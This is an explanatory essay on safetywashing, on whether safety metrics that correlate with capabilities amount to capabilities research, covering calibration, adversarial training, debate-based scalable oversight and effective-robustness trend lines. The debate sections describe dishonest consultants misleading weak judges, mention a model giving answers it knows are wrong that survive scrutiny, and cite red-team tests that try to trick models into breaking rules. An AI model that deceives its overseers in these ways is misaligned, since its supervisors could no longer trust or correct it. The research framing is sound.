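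$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - (q - \mathbb{1}[\text{right}])^2$$

One worry is that this would reward deliberately wrong answers, since a model that gives a wrong answer with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated. The split of the Brier score shows why it doesn't. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. Other penalties don't always reward this policy. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even when stated with the correct confidence, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if stated with zero confidence.

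Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
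| Trained with reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same answers, confidence from a separate model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The figures in the second row match those expected from a model that claims near certainty about everything: (0.63 − 1)² + 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.37. RLCR cut the Brier score to 0.21, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The separate model did nearly as well without changing any answers, since it only judged how likely they were to be right.

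The first row shows why the comparison has to be specified. RLCR seems to add 22.4 points of accuracy over the model before reinforcement learning, but nearly all of that gain comes from reinforcement learning with any sensible reward, and none comes from the calibration penalty. *Causal Inference* makes this point about aspirin, whose effect is undefined until someone specifies the dose, how long the patient takes it and what the alternative is. To find the effect of the calibration penalty, the right comparison is the same training without the penalty.

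Even then, the capability effect isn't exactly zero. On six other question sets, the RLCR model averaged 56.2%, against 53.9% for the model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also found that when a model answers the same question several times, using its stated confidence to choose among the answers can raise accuracy. But when they fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics problems, it had the best calibration of all the methods on other subjects, while its accuracy on those subjects dropped significantly. So even closely related techniques aimed at the same metric can have different capability effects. The later *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same basic reward but also uses the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning, and its stated aim is better calibration without substantially sacrificing accuracy.

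### Adversarial training that raised accuracy

A technique can also raise capabilities when the metric it targets doesn't rise with them. An example is gradient attacks on image classifiers. The attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error, nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this several times, keeping each pixel's change within a set limit. People usually can't see the difference, but the network often misclassifies the picture. Ren and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and found that resistance to these attacks correlated at −41.8% with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

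Work on resisting gradient attacks may still be capabilities work, despite that figure. The main defence, adversarial training, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by about 15 points in some ImageNet experiments. But Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, found that it can raise accuracy instead. They compared ordinary training with standard adversarial training on a mixture of normal and attacked images, and with a modified version called AdvProp. The table shows each method's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

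| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

AdvProp changes batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over a batch of images. Attacked images have different statistics from normal ones, and Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing the two gave the network poor estimates for both. They gave attacked images their own normalisation layers during training and discarded those layers afterwards. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B6 beat the ordinarily trained B7 while using about half the computation.

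Standard adversarial training, without the modification, also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered that of every ResNet. Xie and colleagues say earlier researchers saw only losses because they used weaker networks and stronger attacks, with a limit of 16 brightness levels instead of the 4 that Xie's team used. The effect of adversarial training on capabilities therefore depends on the network and the strength of the attack. *Causal Inference* warns about both kinds of variation. The effect of a transplant may depend on the surgeon, and in Zeus's family the average effect is zero because the transplant would kill six people, save six and make no difference to the other eight.

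This counterexample is weaker than the Brier score in one respect. Xie and colleagues were trying to raise accuracy, and they did so with the standard defence against gradient attacks. But they didn't report how well their networks resist such attacks, so they didn't show that the same network also became much harder to attack.

### What the −41.8% contains

The choice of networks further complicates the negative correlation. Of the 64 networks listed for the gradient attack test in the appendix to Ren and colleagues' paper, 52 are versions of four architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider variants of ResNet-50), nearly all of them adversarially trained at different attack strengths. The other 12 are each the only example of their design. By contrast, the networks in the ImageNet-A test, which uses natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, had standard training, and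 the correlation there was 97.9%.

Networks that share one of the four architectures differ mainly in the strength of their adversarial training. Training against stronger attacks generally makes a network harder to fool and less accurate on normal pictures. The −41.8% correlation is therefore partly a result of how a safety technique affects accuracy, and is much less informative about how robustness changes when developers build more capable networks. A researcher who used it to predict the effect of scale would mistake the effect of adversarial training on accuracy for an effect of capability on robustness.

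It doesn't cleanly measure the technique either, because the 12 other networks are mixed in and the result depends on which attack strengths are in the list. The two vision correlations also come from different sets of networks, so some of the gap between −41.8% and 97.9% may come from differences in the training recipes rather than in the tests.

### Four combinations

A metric may or may not rise with capabilities, and a technique may or may not raise them. The calibration and image experiments include an example of each of the four combinations. The ImageNet-A example is AdvProp, which raised EfficientNet-B7's score on those difficult photographs from 37.7% to 44.7% and also raised its ordinary accuracy. These examples show that all four combinations are possible, but not how common each one is.

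| | Technique does not raise capabilities | Technique raises capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric rises with capabilities across models** | Brier score (95.5%): correcting a model's stated confidence improves the score and leaves every answer unchanged | ImageNet-A (97.9%): AdvProp adds 7.0 points on EfficientNet-B7, and 0.7 points of ordinary accuracy |
| **Metric does not rise with capabilities across models** | Resistance to gradient attacks (−41.8%): adversarial training costs ResNet-50 3.2 points of ordinary accuracy | Resistance to gradient attacks (−41.8%): adversarial training adds 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy on EfficientNet-B7 |

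## Does a capability-correlated metric make the research capabilities work?

Critics of safety research on capability-correlated metrics can argue from incentives as well as from the correlation itself. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The safety metric rises with general capabilities across models.
2. People judge the research by that metric.
3. The easiest way to raise the metric is to raise general capabilities.
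4. So the research is capabilities work.

Ren and colleagues don't set out the argument this way, but their paper contains the parts. They define safetywashing as mistaking a technique for safety research when it doesn't improve a model's safety properties disproportionately to its other properties. But they measure benchmarks, so steps 2 and 3 have to connect benchmarks to techniques. In most of the paper, they claim only that a benchmark highly correlated with capabilities is "liable" to safetywashing, meaning that someone could use it that way. For scalable oversight, they go further and describe many of the methods themselves as repackaged capability work.

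The argument could support three conclusions, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the research is already capabilities work because its techniques make models more capable. The second is that pressure to raise the metric will push the research towards capabilities, whatever it is like today. The third is that the research may be sound safety work, but scale will solve the problem anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else.

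### Is the research capabilities work now?

Step 2 is false whenever researchers judge a technique by its effect on a fixed model. If they report the metric for one network with and without the technique, they can't get a better score by using a larger network. Ren and colleagues note that this kind of comparison is common in out-of-distribution detection, where a model must recognise inputs unlike those it trained on.

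Comparing results on a fixed model rules out scale as the source of an improvement, but the technique itself can still make the model more capable, as AdvProp did with image classifiers. So researchers still have to measure general capabilities before and after applying it.

Step 3 is a claim about cost, which a correlation doesn't measure. A company that is about to release a larger model anyway gets the higher score at no extra cost, but for a university group that can't afford to train one, scaling is the hardest way to raise the score. Even for a group that could do either, the technique can be cheaper. In Shen's calibration experiment, fitting one number on 200 questions gave the 3B model a lower calibration error than the 14B model had before any fitting.

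Step 4 also doesn't follow from the other three, since people don't always take the easiest route. The easiest way for a school to improve its exam results may be to admit stronger pupils. That is a good reason to distrust a school that publishes only its results, but it doesn't show that the school's new reading course works by changing who gets in. Finding out requires comparing similar pupils with and without the course.

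The conclusion does hold when the metric is itself a general capability. QuALITY, for example, tests reading comprehension, which almost anyone would call a general capability. A technique that raises a model's own QuALITY score has raised a capability, even if the researchers held the model fixed. Ren and colleagues warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score is closer to measuring a general capability than its name suggests, and they say that among chat models it seems to be "a rebrand for accuracy".

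The correlation is a useful warning in these cases, but whether the work is capabilities research depends on what the metric measures. For example, a technique can improve the Brier score, which has an even higher correlation with capabilities, without changing any of a model's answers.

### Will the research drift towards capabilities?

Ren and colleagues anticipate the reply that researchers can hold the model fixed. They call this a norm and argue that such norms have historically been weak because follow-up work can ignore them.

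Their main example is corruption robustness, the ability of an image classifier to cope with pictures that are noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes on degraded pictures partly because it makes fewer mistakes on all pictures. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Safetywashing*, and Thomas Dietterich proposed metrics that control for this. The simplest version is the rise in error between clean and corrupted pictures:

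$$\text{rise in error} = E_{\text{corrupted}} - E_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose an older network misclassifies 24% of clean pictures and 60% of corrupted ones, and a newer, larger network misclassifies 16% and 52%. Corruption raises the error of both networks by 36 points, so it does as much damage to the newer one as to the older one. But the newer network looks more robust if a researcher reports only the error on corrupted pictures, which fell by 8 points.

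According to Ren and colleagues, later work drifted from the controlled metrics towards evaluations that correlate more highly with capabilities. They cite one follow-up, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions.

Ren and colleagues give a similar warning about BBQ. Its creators included the questions with a definite answer only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind has reported scores on the definite ones as a safety result. Ren and colleagues conclude that explaining how a benchmark should be used does little good, since nobody enforces the explanation.

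Two of the causes Ren and colleagues describe would make such drift hard to notice. Companies under public or regulatory pressure like to report capability gains as safety gains. People also tend to count whatever a safety team or a well-known safety researcher publishes as safety research, even if the same paper would pass for ordinary capabilities work had someone else written it. Ren and colleagues call this "safety by association".

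The mechanism is plausible, particularly for popular metrics, where the pressure is greatest. But the evidence is two cases that Ren and colleagues picked to make the point, and their own remark about out-of-distribution detection describes a case where the norm has lasted. A better test, which they didn't run, would be to measure the share of papers on each benchmark that hold the model fixed and see whether it falls as the benchmark becomes popular. Drift also happens to a field, so it doesn't invalidate earlier techniques. Even if most work on corruption robustness now consists of training larger models, a technique from 2019 that reduced the rise in error still did what its inventors said.

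Ren and colleagues propose building the control for capabilities into the metric, so that it doesn't depend on researchers choosing to apply it. Root mean square calibration error does this for calibration, because it is essentially the Brier score without the refinement term. This is harder to do for other properties. To separate honesty from accuracy, MASK had to establish what each model believed before it could measure whether the model was lying.

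### Should safety researchers leave the problem to scale?

The argument about priorities takes its name from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In Ren and colleagues' summary, computing power keeps getting more plentiful, so methods that make good use of more of it outperform methods designed to get the best performance from a fixed amount.

Ren and colleagues argue that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and correlates highly with capabilities, later models will probably do better on that property even if today's models struggle. Researchers who spend years fixing the problem in current models may find that it would have gone away in the next generation anyway, so they would do better to work on problems that persist or get worse with scale. Ren and colleagues also worry about a period in which AI systems do much of AI research, when safety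 work may get only a small share of the computing power and can't waste it.

The argument doesn't imply that the research is capabilities work, because someone could accept that a calibration technique has no effect on capabilities and still think safety researchers have more urgent things to do. But the argument needs several assumptions that a correlation can't establish.

One assumption behind the forecast is that developers will keep using a similar training recipe. Ren and colleagues limit the forecast to "the current mainstream class of models", and the differences between base and chat models show how much a change of recipe can matter.

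Another assumption is that the benchmark captures the part of the problem that matters. Ren and colleagues note that if the dangerous edge cases in alignment persist as models improve, as many alignment researchers expect, then current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. A high correlation may therefore mean that scale is solving the problem, or that the test covers only the part that scale solves. Their appendix results for instruction following show how this could happen.

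| Test of instruction following | What the model has to do | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word count | 57.8% |
| RuLES, basic | Keep to a stated rule in a simple scenario | 41.6% |
| RuLES, benign | Keep to the rule while answering unrelated requests | 23.5% |
| RuLES, red team | Keep to the rule while a user tries to trick it into breaking it | 16.1% |

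A researcher who had only IFEval might leave instruction following to scale. The red-team results give no reason to expect that more capable models will resist people who try to talk them out of their rules, which is the situation a safety researcher cares about most. (With only 26 models, the smaller gaps in the table could be noise. The gap between the top and bottom rows is harder to dismiss.)

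The forecast also has to show how good models will be by the time they are dangerous, but a rank correlation shows only that more capable models score better. Even if a new model makes half as many harmful mistakes per task, the total grows fivefold if people give it ten times as many tasks.

Finally, scale helps only the people who use the larger model. Many people will keep using small models because they are cheap, even after better ones exist.

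Ren and colleagues would like developers to adopt techniques that tie safety to scale. If the correlation exists because developers have adopted such a technique, researchers can leave the problem alone only as long as developers keep using it.

### Scalable oversight and the debate experiments

Scalable oversight is the hardest case for both sides, because its researchers work with data that plainly measure capabilities. The paper introducing GPQA, a graduate-level science test, says that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Across chat models, GPQA scores have a 77.7% correlation with general capabilities, and QuALITY scores have an 88.8% correlation. From this, Ren and colleagues infer that many methods developed on such data are general capability enhancement under another name, focused on improving answers to mathematics and other questions. They add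 that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work on mathematical performance, citing one paper on training models by checking each step of a solution and another on generating difficult mathematics problems.

Whether the inference is right depends on what the researchers measure. In the debate experiments, it isn't the model's own score on the benchmark.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy for both.

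In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on some of the harder questions in QuALITY, which are about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. A judge who couldn't read the story, either a person or a language model, then chose between the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it.

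Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. The table gives the share of questions that judges got right.

| What the judge had | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
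| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study of the same kind of question, and Khan and colleagues regard it as a lower bound. In both columns, debate raised accuracy 28 points above the unaided judge's.

A normal QuALITY score corresponds to the bottom row, because it counts the answers a model gets right after reading the text. That is the score that correlates so highly with capabilities. The quantity of interest in a debate experiment is the gain for a fixed judge:

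$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}(\text{judge with debate}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{judge alone})$$

The two quantities measure different things about a system, even though they use the same questions. A company could train a model that reads stories perfectly without learning anything about whether a judge who hasn't read them can tell an honest debater from a dishonest one.

However, the gain depends partly on capabilities. Better judges made more accurate decisions. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debater to measure how persuasive each was, and judges were more accurate when they heard more persuasive debaters. The underlying language model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, so one would expect debate to improve as models do.

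With consultants, the effect went the other way. When Khan and colleagues made the consultant more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the consultant improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. If these experiments measured only progress in capabilities, the rules wouldn't have determined whether more skilful advisers helped or misled the judge.

### Debate across nine kinds of question

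Much of the gain in Khan's experiment came from getting information to a judge who lacked it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. It used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and each of four models as judge. In three sets, as in Khan's experiment, only the debaters can read the article the questions are about. Five are "closed" tasks, where nothing is hidden from the judge, including mathematics, logic, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. The last set has questions with images.

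Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues caution that this is a low bar, since the consultant is wrong half the time. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers alone. Where the judge lacked the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On the closed tasks, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone, closed tasks |
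|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows the most informative about oversight, because Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. If they are right, debate gives a small benefit or none when the judge isn't missing any information. More rounds of argument didn't help.

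In the bottom row, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after listening to two copies of itself argue than it did alone. If debate were a way to make models better at answering questions, it should have done better. GPT-4 Turbo also did worse in Khan's data, where it got 92.5% when it read the story and 76% when it relied on two copies of itself. Anyone who only wanted the best answer would ask the strong model directly, so debate makes sense if the person asking doesn't trust that model's answer.

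Other researchers have used debate between models to raise accuracy, for instance in translation and mathematical reasoning. Kenton and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of this work, and cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that such debate does no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of answers. Ren and colleagues' description fits this work much better than it fits the oversight experiments, though both lines of research use the word "debate" and often the same kind of data.

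### Catching the stronger model's mistakes

Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend, as it normally would in use. It chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images.

Under consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced when the consultant had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. If a developer used that judge's approval as a training signal, it would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. When a second model argued the opposite case, judges caught far more of the strong model's mistakes, though they also rejected more of its correct answers.

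This difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy. On the questions with an article, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant than with a debate, which is unsurprising because the consultant was right 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 88% and catch none of its mistakes. If the next model were right 95% of the time, the same judge would score 95% without getting better at oversight.

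An oversight researcher who reported only the judge's overall accuracy would therefore have a metric that rises with scale, and Ren and colleagues' warning would fully apply. Accuracy on the questions that the strong model gets wrong avoids this problem, but it is still an imperfect measure, because stronger models tend to fail on harder questions, which the judge may also find harder.

### Debate as a training method

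These experiments don't settle whether scalable oversight will turn out to be capabilities work, because they tested debate only on finished models. A major reason to study debate is to use it in training, and Kenton and colleagues say their results aren't direct evidence about that use. They do mention a 2023 progress report by Ansh Radhakrishnan, which described promising results from training debaters on QuALITY with reinforcement learning.

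Kenton and colleagues hope that future training runs will improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task. When the task is mathematics or science, debate would therefore improve the debaters' capabilities if it worked as its supporters intend.

Ren and colleagues include a version of this worry in a list of arguments for and against scalable oversight. Developers currently rely on human judgments to train models. Once people can no longer tell a model's better answers from its worse ones, further progress will need a superhuman source of feedback, which oversight research supplies. On this view, the field works on a bottleneck that capabilities researchers haven't reached yet. The list also includes an argument in favor of scalable oversight, that nobody can supervise a superhuman system without it. Ren and colleagues put both arguments under the heading "dubious" and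 consider verbal arguments like these a poor guide in general.

The two arguments are compatible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for AI systems that match or exceed very skilled people at most non-physical tasks. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help with it. Their example of what could go wrong is a model that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. To prevent this, they would first improve oversight and then use it to improve the model. The better feedback could make the model more honest, more skilful or both, and only comparing training runs could show how much of each.

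The experiments also leave the safety effect uncertain. The models that played the dishonest debater were trained with RLHF, which rewards honesty among other things, so they may have argued for wrong answers less well than a deceptive model would. Khan and colleagues add that their method depends on quotations that a program can check. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not tell.

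Later work has partly moved away from benchmarks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the already common situation in which one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. This has the same structure as consultancy, the weaker arrangement in the experiments. The paper cites formal analyses that prove guarantees against dishonest models, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) for debate and by Chen and colleagues (2026) for single-model protocols.

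Training a larger model cannot improve a theorem, so the argument from incentives does not apply to theoretical research. Such research has other limits. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, and real training may not converge.

### Two meanings of safetywashing

The word "safetywashing" also causes trouble in this debate because critics may use it for a method, a benchmark or a motive. This problem came up in an online forum dispute about a safety research fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One participant complained that two papers from the programme's latest round weren't mainly about safety. He was most critical of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes a way to generate a training signal for tasks without human labels. According to its abstract, the method can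 improve the training of leading models.

The critic rejected the paper's safety results, arguing that TruthfulQA isn't really a test of honesty and that the test of helpfulness and harmlessness consisted almost entirely of innocuous requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle. He also rejected the defence that the method was a form of scalable oversight, because he thought that by that standard any method by which AI helps to train better AI would count as safety research.

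Another participant replied that people use "safetywashing" in two senses. In the older sense, which comes from "greenwashing", a company's desire for good publicity leads to fake or merely safety-themed research that few of those involved expect to reduce serious risks. In the other sense, which he took from *Safetywashing*, someone advertises a benchmark as a safety benchmark although it correlates highly with capabilities and mostly encourages developers to improve them. He thought neither applied to the fellowship, and pointed out that a paper isn't safetywashing just because it uses TruthfulQA, which correlates with capabilities.

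That last point is again about the difference between benchmarks and techniques. His second definition is about benchmarks, while Ren and colleagues' own definition is about techniques. By their definition, the fellowship paper would be safetywashing if its method failed to improve safety disproportionately and people took it for safety research anyway. TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

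The participants also disagreed about whether safetywashing has to be intentional. The defender of the fellowship said the older sense of the word requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" is a contradiction. Another participant answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious plan, and that with billions of dollars at stake, a company's incentives can shape which mistakes its researchers make without any of them noticing. A third, who knew some of the people involved, thought this amounted to a personal attack. This participant thought that if the papers were bad for safety, the simpler explanation was that the researchers were wrong.

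The two senses of safetywashing need different evidence. In Ren and colleagues' sense, a sincere researcher can safetywash if people accept a technique as safety work when it mainly raises capabilities, and measuring the technique can show whether it does. In the greenwashing sense, a technique with no effect on capabilities could still be safetywashing if a company promoted it for show and it did nothing for safety. Measuring the technique would show that it did nothing for safety, but not why the company promoted it.

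One participant defended the disputed method without relying on TruthfulQA. He argued that developers will train models on tasks too hard for people to label reliably, and that models trained on unreliable labels may learn to exploit the errors. If a method that needs no labels produces most of the same capabilities without teaching models to exploit errors, it improves safety compared with the training that would otherwise have happened. He called the argument fairly plausible and named its weak points, including the assumption that the method teaches a model the behaviour people want rather than something else that fits the examples.

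## Measuring a technique against the trend line

To show that a technique makes a model safer, a researcher needs to estimate how safe the model would have been without it. One way is to plot the safety scores of many ordinary models against their general capabilities and fit a line through the points. This *trend line* gives the expected safety score for an ordinary model at each level of capability. If a technique lifts a model above the line, it has improved the safety score by more than extra capability normally would.

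Suppose the trend line is S = 0.8 × C, where S is a model's safety score and C is its capabilities score. A model with a capabilities score of 60 and a safety score of 48 is on this line. The table shows three techniques a researcher might try on that model.

| Technique | Capabilities | Safety | Expected safety at that capability | Distance above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
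| P | 65 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Q | 60 | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| R | 55 | 50 | 44 | 6 |

Technique P adds 4 points of safety, but an ordinary model with capabilities of 65 would score the same on safety, so P gains nothing beyond the trend. Technique Q adds 7 points of safety without changing capabilities, like model B in Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram.

R is harder to judge. It adds only 2 points of safety, but it also makes the model 5 points less capable. Less capable models normally score lower on safety, so the model with R ends up 6 points above the line. A developer who needs capabilities of 60 can't use R on this model. But if larger models with R also stay 6 points above the line, the developer could train a larger one that reaches capabilities of 60 and safety of 54, in effect using more computing power to get the extra safety.

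### Effective robustness

The method comes from research on image classifiers, which usually make more mistakes on pictures from a different source than their training pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), accuracy on the standard ImageNet test plays roughly the role that capabilities play here, and accuracy on pictures from another source is the property to improve. As with corruption robustness, a higher score on those pictures may only mean that a model is a better classifier in general.

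Taori and colleagues therefore define a model's *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new pictures, and β gives the accuracy on the new pictures that one would expect from an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. To find β, they took 78 classifiers whose developers had made no special effort at robustness, converted both accuracies to log-odds, fitted a straight line and converted back. (A straight line through the raw percentages could predict accuracies above 100%.)

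Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. For ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built by repeating the procedure used for the original, the trend line fits almost perfectly. Years of better network designs had improved accuracy on the new pictures about as much as gains on the original test would predict. Most robustness techniques did no better on natural photographs than the trend line predicted, even when they worked well against artificial noise or attacks.

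The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best such model cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network, trained on the same collection of 300 million images, was slightly below the trend line.

Technique R has a real counterpart in these results. One test shows a classifier many near-identical frames from short video clips and scores it on the frame where it does worst. Adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line on this test. But Taori and colleagues also measured *relative robustness*, the difference between each treated network and its untreated version. It averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 networks, so the treated networks did worse on this test than the untreated ones. They were above the line only because their standard accuracy had fallen so far.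 Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful technique has to do well on both measures. One network did so on ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects. It combined adversarial training with a change to its design, and was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points better than its untreated version.

### What moves a model along the line

The trend line works as a baseline only if ordinary ways of improving a model move it along the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models on tasks that included classifying everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs. In one set of experiments they varied the size of the networks, the training settings, the length of training and the share of the training data used, from 1% to 80%. All of these changes moved models up or down the same line. Models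 built with older methods that don't use neural networks also fell on it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of why this happens. Picture two classes of pictures as two clouds of points in a space with a great many dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. New pictures differ from the old ones in three ways: the gap between the clouds changes by a factor α, the clouds spread out by a factor γ, and their centres move some distance in a random direction. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the last change hardly matters. The first two affect every classifier in the same way:

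$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)$$

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the percentage scale near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the old pictures gets about 75.8% on the new ones, and one with 97.7% gets about 91.9%.

In this model, a classifier can rise clearly above the line only if its training contained some information about the direction in which the pictures would change. Pretraining on other data might provide that information. The argument also fails if someone chooses the direction after inspecting the classifiers, which is roughly what a gradient attack does. That fits the finding that classifiers with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely in how well they resist attacks.

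### Anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same idea to an actual safety metric. Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, flags unfamiliar inputs so that a person or a backup system can take over. The detector gives each input an anomaly score. Researchers usually measure its quality by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. If three normal pictures score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two anomalies score 0.5 and 0.9, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

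Hendrycks and Mazeika plot this measure against ImageNet accuracy. More accurate classifiers are also better at detecting anomalies, so researchers who care only about accuracy also improve detection. But if the trend continued to 100% accuracy, it would reach an AUROC of only about 88%. A classifier that never mislabelled an ImageNet picture would still put roughly one pair in eight in the wrong order. To do better, researchers need techniques that shift the line upwards. One method in the plot only moves a model along the trend, but Hendrycks and Mazeika take the plot as evidence that other methods can improve detection without adding much capability.

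The 88% is an extrapolation, and trends can bend. If it is roughly right, though, more accurate classifiers alone won't solve anomaly detection.

### Techniques that tie safety to scale

A technique can also succeed by changing the slope of the trend line. Ren and colleagues propose judging safety techniques partly by how far they "entangle safety benchmark performance with scale", so that larger models become safer by default.

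Suppose every untreated model scores 40 on some safety metric, whatever its capabilities score. One technique adds a flat 10 points. Another adds half a point for each point of capabilities. Both raise the safety score to 50 on a small model with a capabilities score of 20, so a researcher who tested only that model would see no difference. On a model with a capabilities score of 80, the flat technique still gives 50, but the other gives 80. To tell the techniques apart, researchers have to test both on models of several sizes and compare how the safety score changes with capabilities.

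If every developer then adopts the better technique, ordinary models follow the line S = 40 + 0.5 × C. As in the earlier example of six models that all received the same technique, the high correlation reflects past safety work. A new model that uses the technique falls exactly on the line, so the technique gets no credit under this method.

Adversarial training of language models may be a partial example. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computation. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, because attacks improved faster with extra computation than defences did. The paper suggests that defence might gain the advantage in the long run if models and adversarial training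 kept growing.

A correlation between safety and capability in finished products is harder to interpret. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer over long tasks and found that models better at following instructions also tended to behave more safely. The pattern was clearest among proprietary models, and the paper suggests safety tuning as one likely reason, along with better instruction following and reasoning. It didn't separate these causes, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from deliberate safety work.

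### Which models set the baseline

A technique's distance from the trend line depends on how the line was drawn and what is on the horizontal axis. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how much these choices can matter. Models like CLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, had seemed far more robust than ordinary classifiers. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and tested both on ImageNetV2.

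The YFCC models were generally above the line for ImageNet models when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models when the baseline was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. Each group looked more robust when the baseline test didn't match its training data, because a model does relatively badly on such a test. Its expected score on the new pictures is therefore low, which makes its actual score look impressive.

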